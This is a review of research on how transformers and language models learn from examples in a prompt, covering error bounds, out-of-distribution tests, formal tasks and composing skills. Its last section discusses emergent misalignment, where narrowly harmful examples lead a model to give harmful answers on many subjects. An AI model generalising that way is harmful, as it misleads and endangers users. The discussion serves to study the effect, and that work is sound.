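The factor in front is about 1.1. The problem is $\eta/w$, which grows exponentially with the length of the source's program. If that program is 20 bits long, the ideal predictor's total error is at most about 14. If the network's average loss is just 0.001 bits above the ideal, the bound rises to about 1,170.

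Li and Teng prove that errors of the order this bound allows can occur. Suppose one source always begins with a string that has a probability of one in a million under the training mixture. A network could match the ideal predictor everywhere except after that string, where it gives 0 and 1 equal probability for each of the next 1,000 bits. Its average loss would rise by at most 0.001 bits, because the string is so rare in training. But on that source, its total squared error would be 500.

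Averages hide such failures. If test tasks are as common as they were in training, the average extra error is at most $\eta\ln 2$, or 0.0007 in the example. If they are up to $C$ times as common, the bound grows roughly as $\log C + C\eta$, and is about 12 for $C = 1{,}000$. For a task that training never included, no finite $C$ exists, so there is no guarantee. The theorem implies that including more of a rare task in training would improve its guarantee. If a family of tasks now makes up 1% of training sequences, its guarantee depends on that 1%, however rare the family was before.

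This makes the program account's requirement for prior weight much stricter. An ideal learner can overcome a low prior with a few more demonstrations, but a trained network may still do badly on rare tasks. Task retrieval also predicts poor performance on rare tasks, so finding it in experiments wouldn't favour either account.

### Adding two familiar functions

Theorems such as Wies and colleagues' assume that the prompt's task belongs to the training mixture. Lampinen and colleagues call for testing models on genuinely new tasks and studying how success depends on the way those tasks relate to the training tasks.

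Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni ran tests of this kind on small transformers in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (2023). They trained one network on a mixture of two families, linear functions with 20 random weights and linear functions with all but two weights set to zero. Given 16 examples, it did about as well on each family as a network trained on that family alone, so having to work out which family a prompt came from barely reduced its accuracy.

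Another network, trained on straight lines and waves, fitted both well. When the examples came from a weighted sum of a line and a wave, its predictions were reasonable if one part dominated, but erratic and barely related to the examples if both contributed substantially.

"Add the line and the wave" is a very short program for a learner that already has both parts. A learner that builds programs from parts should have found it, so the sum seems to have been missing from this network's hypothesis space. An exact Bayesian learner with the training mixture as its prior would also have failed. The training labels contained no noise, so this learner would rule out any line or wave that didn't fit the examples exactly, and examples of the sum would leave it no functions to average. Task retrieval also predicts the failure if each family counts as a stored task. Regression explains the failure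 less well, because a learner with suitable lines and waves among its features would fit their sum easily.

Yadlowsky and colleagues also tested waves with unusual frequencies. The average frequency in training was 1, and only about 100 of a billion training examples would have had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The network handled moderately rare frequencies but failed on extreme ones. The extreme waves belong to the training distribution but have very little prior weight, so failing on them added almost nothing to the training loss, as in Li and Teng's construction.

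It is unclear how far these results apply to language models. The networks read and produced plain numbers, and when Yadlowsky and colleagues tried to train a version that used tokens, they could not reduce its loss much.

### Leaving the training region

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, tested how much of a family of functions a network has to see before it can handle the rest. They used linear functions of ten numbers and gave all the weight vectors length 1, so each function was a point on a sphere. They trained only on points within a certain angle of a fixed pole and tested on the whole sphere.

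When the training angle was below about 120°, the networks did well inside the region and worse outside it. Above 120°, the error was about the same everywhere, even next to the opposite pole, where there were no training functions. With noisy labels, the threshold rose to about 135°. A version with yes-or-no labels and one with a small nonlinear function had similar thresholds.

The threshold was around 120° with three weights as well as with ten. A region that extends 120° from the pole covers about 94% of the sphere in ten dimensions but only 75% in three, so the threshold doesn't seem to arise just because there is hardly anything left to generalise to. The threshold also stayed the same when the network had two layers instead of ten.

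An exact Bayesian learner whose prior covers only the training region can at best pick the function in that region closest to the target. Goddard and colleagues' networks did better because they did not fit the training prior exactly. Raventós and colleagues found something similar when they varied the number of training tasks. So we can't infer a network's hypothesis space from its training data.

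A preference for simplicity during training could explain the change. Knowing the region is useful when it is narrow, and the specialised networks beat least squares when they had few examples. Knowing a wide region helps little, and "any linear function" is a shorter description than "any linear function within 150° of this direction". This explanation would be consistent with Wurgaft and colleagues' trade-off between fit and complexity, although Goddard and colleagues did not test it. Networks trained on a wide region still failed, even inside that region, when their training included too few distinct functions.

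Above the threshold, the networks performed much like least squares, as the regression account predicts. Below it they did not, since least squares works equally well for every direction and the networks did not. *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression* (Hill, Eyre and Creager, 2025) found a sharper failure. According to Goddard and colleagues, their networks could not learn functions whose weight vectors were at right angles to all those in training.

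Suppose that every training function uses only the first five of ten inputs and every test function uses only the last five. Least squares would solve both. But nothing in training required the network to use the last five inputs, so its hypothesis space probably doesn't include functions of them. Goddard and colleagues' regions were different, because even a narrow region around a pole includes some variation in every direction. The type of gap in the training tasks may therefore matter more than its size.

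The inputs can also change while the family of functions stays the same. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) reports that a simplified transformer trained on linear regression fails when the distribution of inputs shifts. One-step gradient descent shows how this can happen, because its step size suits only inputs of the size that the network saw in training. For (10, 20) and (20, 40), the step size of 0.2 that turned (1, 2) and (2, 4) into "double" gives a weight of 0.2 × (10×20 + 20×40) = 200 instead of 2.

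A learner that had settled on "double" would have no such trouble, so this failure favours regression over search. But the failure isn't inevitable. Larger transformers did better in the same study, especially when trained on varied inputs. Garg and colleagues had also found that in-context learning of linear functions can work despite a shift between training and the prompt, or between the demonstrations and the query.

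### Language models on formal tasks

De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, tested four language models, including GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, on nine tasks with rules that a simple machine could follow. Each model made 1.89 million predictions. Prompts held up to 100 demonstrations, and some also described the task or asked for written steps. De Wynter deliberately mislabelled 5% of the data, so a model that had learned the rule perfectly would score 95%.

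The table gives the accuracy of the best prompt for each task, averaged across models, and that of the best conventional learning method:

| Task | Language models | Conventional method |
|---|---|---|
| Does the string contain "abcabb"? | 94% | 87% |
| Does it have an even number of zeros? | 80% | 95% |
| Do these stack operations give this result? | 73% | 72% |
| Is the second string the first one reversed? | 61% | 72% |
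| Do these moves solve the maze? | 63% | not tested |
| What is the vending machine's final balance? | 16% | not tested |

The conventional methods trained on 2,000 examples, which puts the language models at a disadvantage in the comparison. On most tasks, average performance was best with 50 to 100 demonstrations. The Occam bound would lead us to expect a number of this order of magnitude for short rules without a helpful prior.

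The models probably failed the vending machine task because they couldn't apply the rule. No model scored above 20%, even when the prompt described the task or included the formal rules behind the data. More demonstrations made almost no difference. A model that can't do the arithmetic will fail even if it infers the rule correctly, so this result doesn't distinguish the program account from other accounts.

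De Wynter then kept the demonstrations the same and drew the test inputs from increasingly different distributions. Accuracy fell with all the main kinds of prompt, and about three times as steeply with chain of thought as with the others. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning, but not a robust one, and that it relies on statistical features of the prompt.

The similarity account predicts this decline, because the shifted inputs are less like the demonstrations. A learner that had found the right rule should be unaffected, unless the shift also makes the rule harder to apply. Some of the shifts probably did, since one changed the size of the mazes. The steeper decline with chain of thought became hard to see when de Wynter excluded answers in the wrong format, so it may have been partly due to models no longer following the output format.

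De Wynter also uses a very strict standard, under which a task counts as learned only if the error stays low on inputs from any distribution. The Occam bound doesn't guarantee this, and no learner could guarantee it from the demonstrations alone, because two rules can agree on every demonstration and still differ on other inputs. The experiment left out models trained to reason at length, which De Wynter expects to do better but to remain sensitive to distribution shifts.

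In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) tested language models on patterns of random tokens. In one task, each demonstration is a short list of random tokens followed by the token at a fixed position in that list, such as the second, and the model has to give the token at the same position in a new list. They used Pythia, a family of open models of various sizes, with saved versions from different stages of training.

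The models could follow such patterns, which they are very unlikely to have memorised, but they did worse when the patterns consisted of rarer tokens. "Output the second token" works equally well for any tokens, so a model that ran it as a symbolic program should be just as accurate on rare tokens as on common ones. Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is more than memorisation but less than a symbolic algorithm.

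The program account could still hold if the models find the right rule but run it badly on rare tokens. The similarity account does not need this extra assumption. If the network matches and copies tokens using learned vectors, it should do so less reliably for tokens that were rare in training, because their vectors were trained less.

### Combining skills from the prompt

In these tests the model had to find one rule for the whole prompt. A program learner should also be able to learn two rules from the same prompt and chain them. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 open models. In one task, the symbol * before two words means "replace each word with its opposite", and # after them means "swap the words", so the answer to "* Rich Humble #" is "Proud Poor". The prompt contained examples of each skill alone, usually along with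 a few examples of the combination.

Learning the parts separately could save a lot of data. Suppose a task chains six steps, each chosen from 100 basic operations. If the learner treats the chain as a single unknown rule, the Occam bound requires 307 examples for an error below 10% with 95% confidence. Liu and colleagues prove that 94 examples of each step are enough to identify the whole chain, provided that the learner knows which step each example belongs to and that any two operations differ on more than 10% of inputs. As steps are added, the number of examples needed grows proportionally for a single unknown rule, but the number needed for each step grows only logarithmically when the steps are learned separately.

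The models didn't get this benefit. More examples of the combination raised their accuracy, but more examples of the single skills generally lowered it. For the 13-billion-weight Llama, accuracy fell by 7.5% as the number of examples of each skill rose from 2 to 30. The models often carried out only one of the two skills, and did so more often when the prompt contained more examples of that skill.

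This is strong evidence against search in these models. "Replace the words with their opposites and stop" gives the wrong answer on every example of the combination, so a learner that tested rules on all the demonstrations would reject it, however many single-skill examples were added. If each demonstration instead adds weight to the task it resembles, as in the similarity account, the model should apply a single skill more often as examples of that skill are added. Xiong and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they mixed several tasks in one prompt.

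However, accuracy on the combined rule improved when Liu and colleagues rewrote the prompts so that every example showed which step it belonged to, with question marks for the missing steps. With 30 examples of each skill and two of the combination, the larger Mistral model's average accuracy rose from 71.2% to 87.5%. Llama 3.3's rose from 77.2% to 91.3%, although ordinary chain-of-thought examples helped Llama just as much. So the models could often apply the combined rule once the prompt laid out its structure, but they had trouble working out that structure themselves. Liu and colleagues did not test the strongest models of the time.

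### When the model picks too broad a rule

A learner can also generalise further than intended. In 2025, Afonin and colleagues found that a prompt with harmful examples on a narrow subject can lead a model to give harmful answers on a broad range of subjects.

The examples don't distinguish the intended rule from a wider one. Suppose every demonstration gives harmful medical advice. "Give harmful advice about medicine" and "give harmful advice" predict all of them equally well. If the wider rule has a prior of 0.001 and the narrower one 0.0001, the odds are ten to one in favour of the wider rule before the first demonstration, and more demonstrations of the same kind don't change them.

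Some evidence that models favour the wider rule comes from fine-tuning. Soligo et al. (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, studied the same kind of generalisation in models fine-tuned on narrowly harmful data. The models could learn to be harmful only in the narrow domain, but this took an extra term in the training loss. The general solution reached a lower loss, was more robust to perturbations, and had more influence on the model's predictions for the kind of text it originally learned from. This is roughly what one would expect if the wider rule had the higher prior, though it is indirect evidence about prompts, which don't change any weights.

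Harmless examples can also produce broad generalisation. Further training on innocuous facts about a historical figure can make a model adopt that figure's persona when it answers unrelated questions. *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that examples in a prompt can have a similar effect. But the effect did not appear with three other sets of examples, about German cities, Israeli dishes and the names of birds. An earlier attempt to produce broadly harmful behaviour through prompts had also failed. The hypothesis account can explain both the successes and the failures if we choose the priors after seeing the results, so these results support it only weakly. Task retrieval explains them about as well, since the examples may call up a character that the model learned from its training text.

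Adding a few harmless answers on other subjects would be a better test. Suppose the prompt contains 50 harmful medical answers, and the learner assigns a one-in-ten chance to any answer breaking the rule. Each harmless answer about car repair then favours the narrower rule, that only medical answers are harmful, by a factor of nine. Two of them turn odds of ten to one for the wider rule into about eight to one against it, so the model's harmful answers should then be mostly about medicine. If the demonstrations count only as votes, two harmless answers against 50 harmful ones should change very little.
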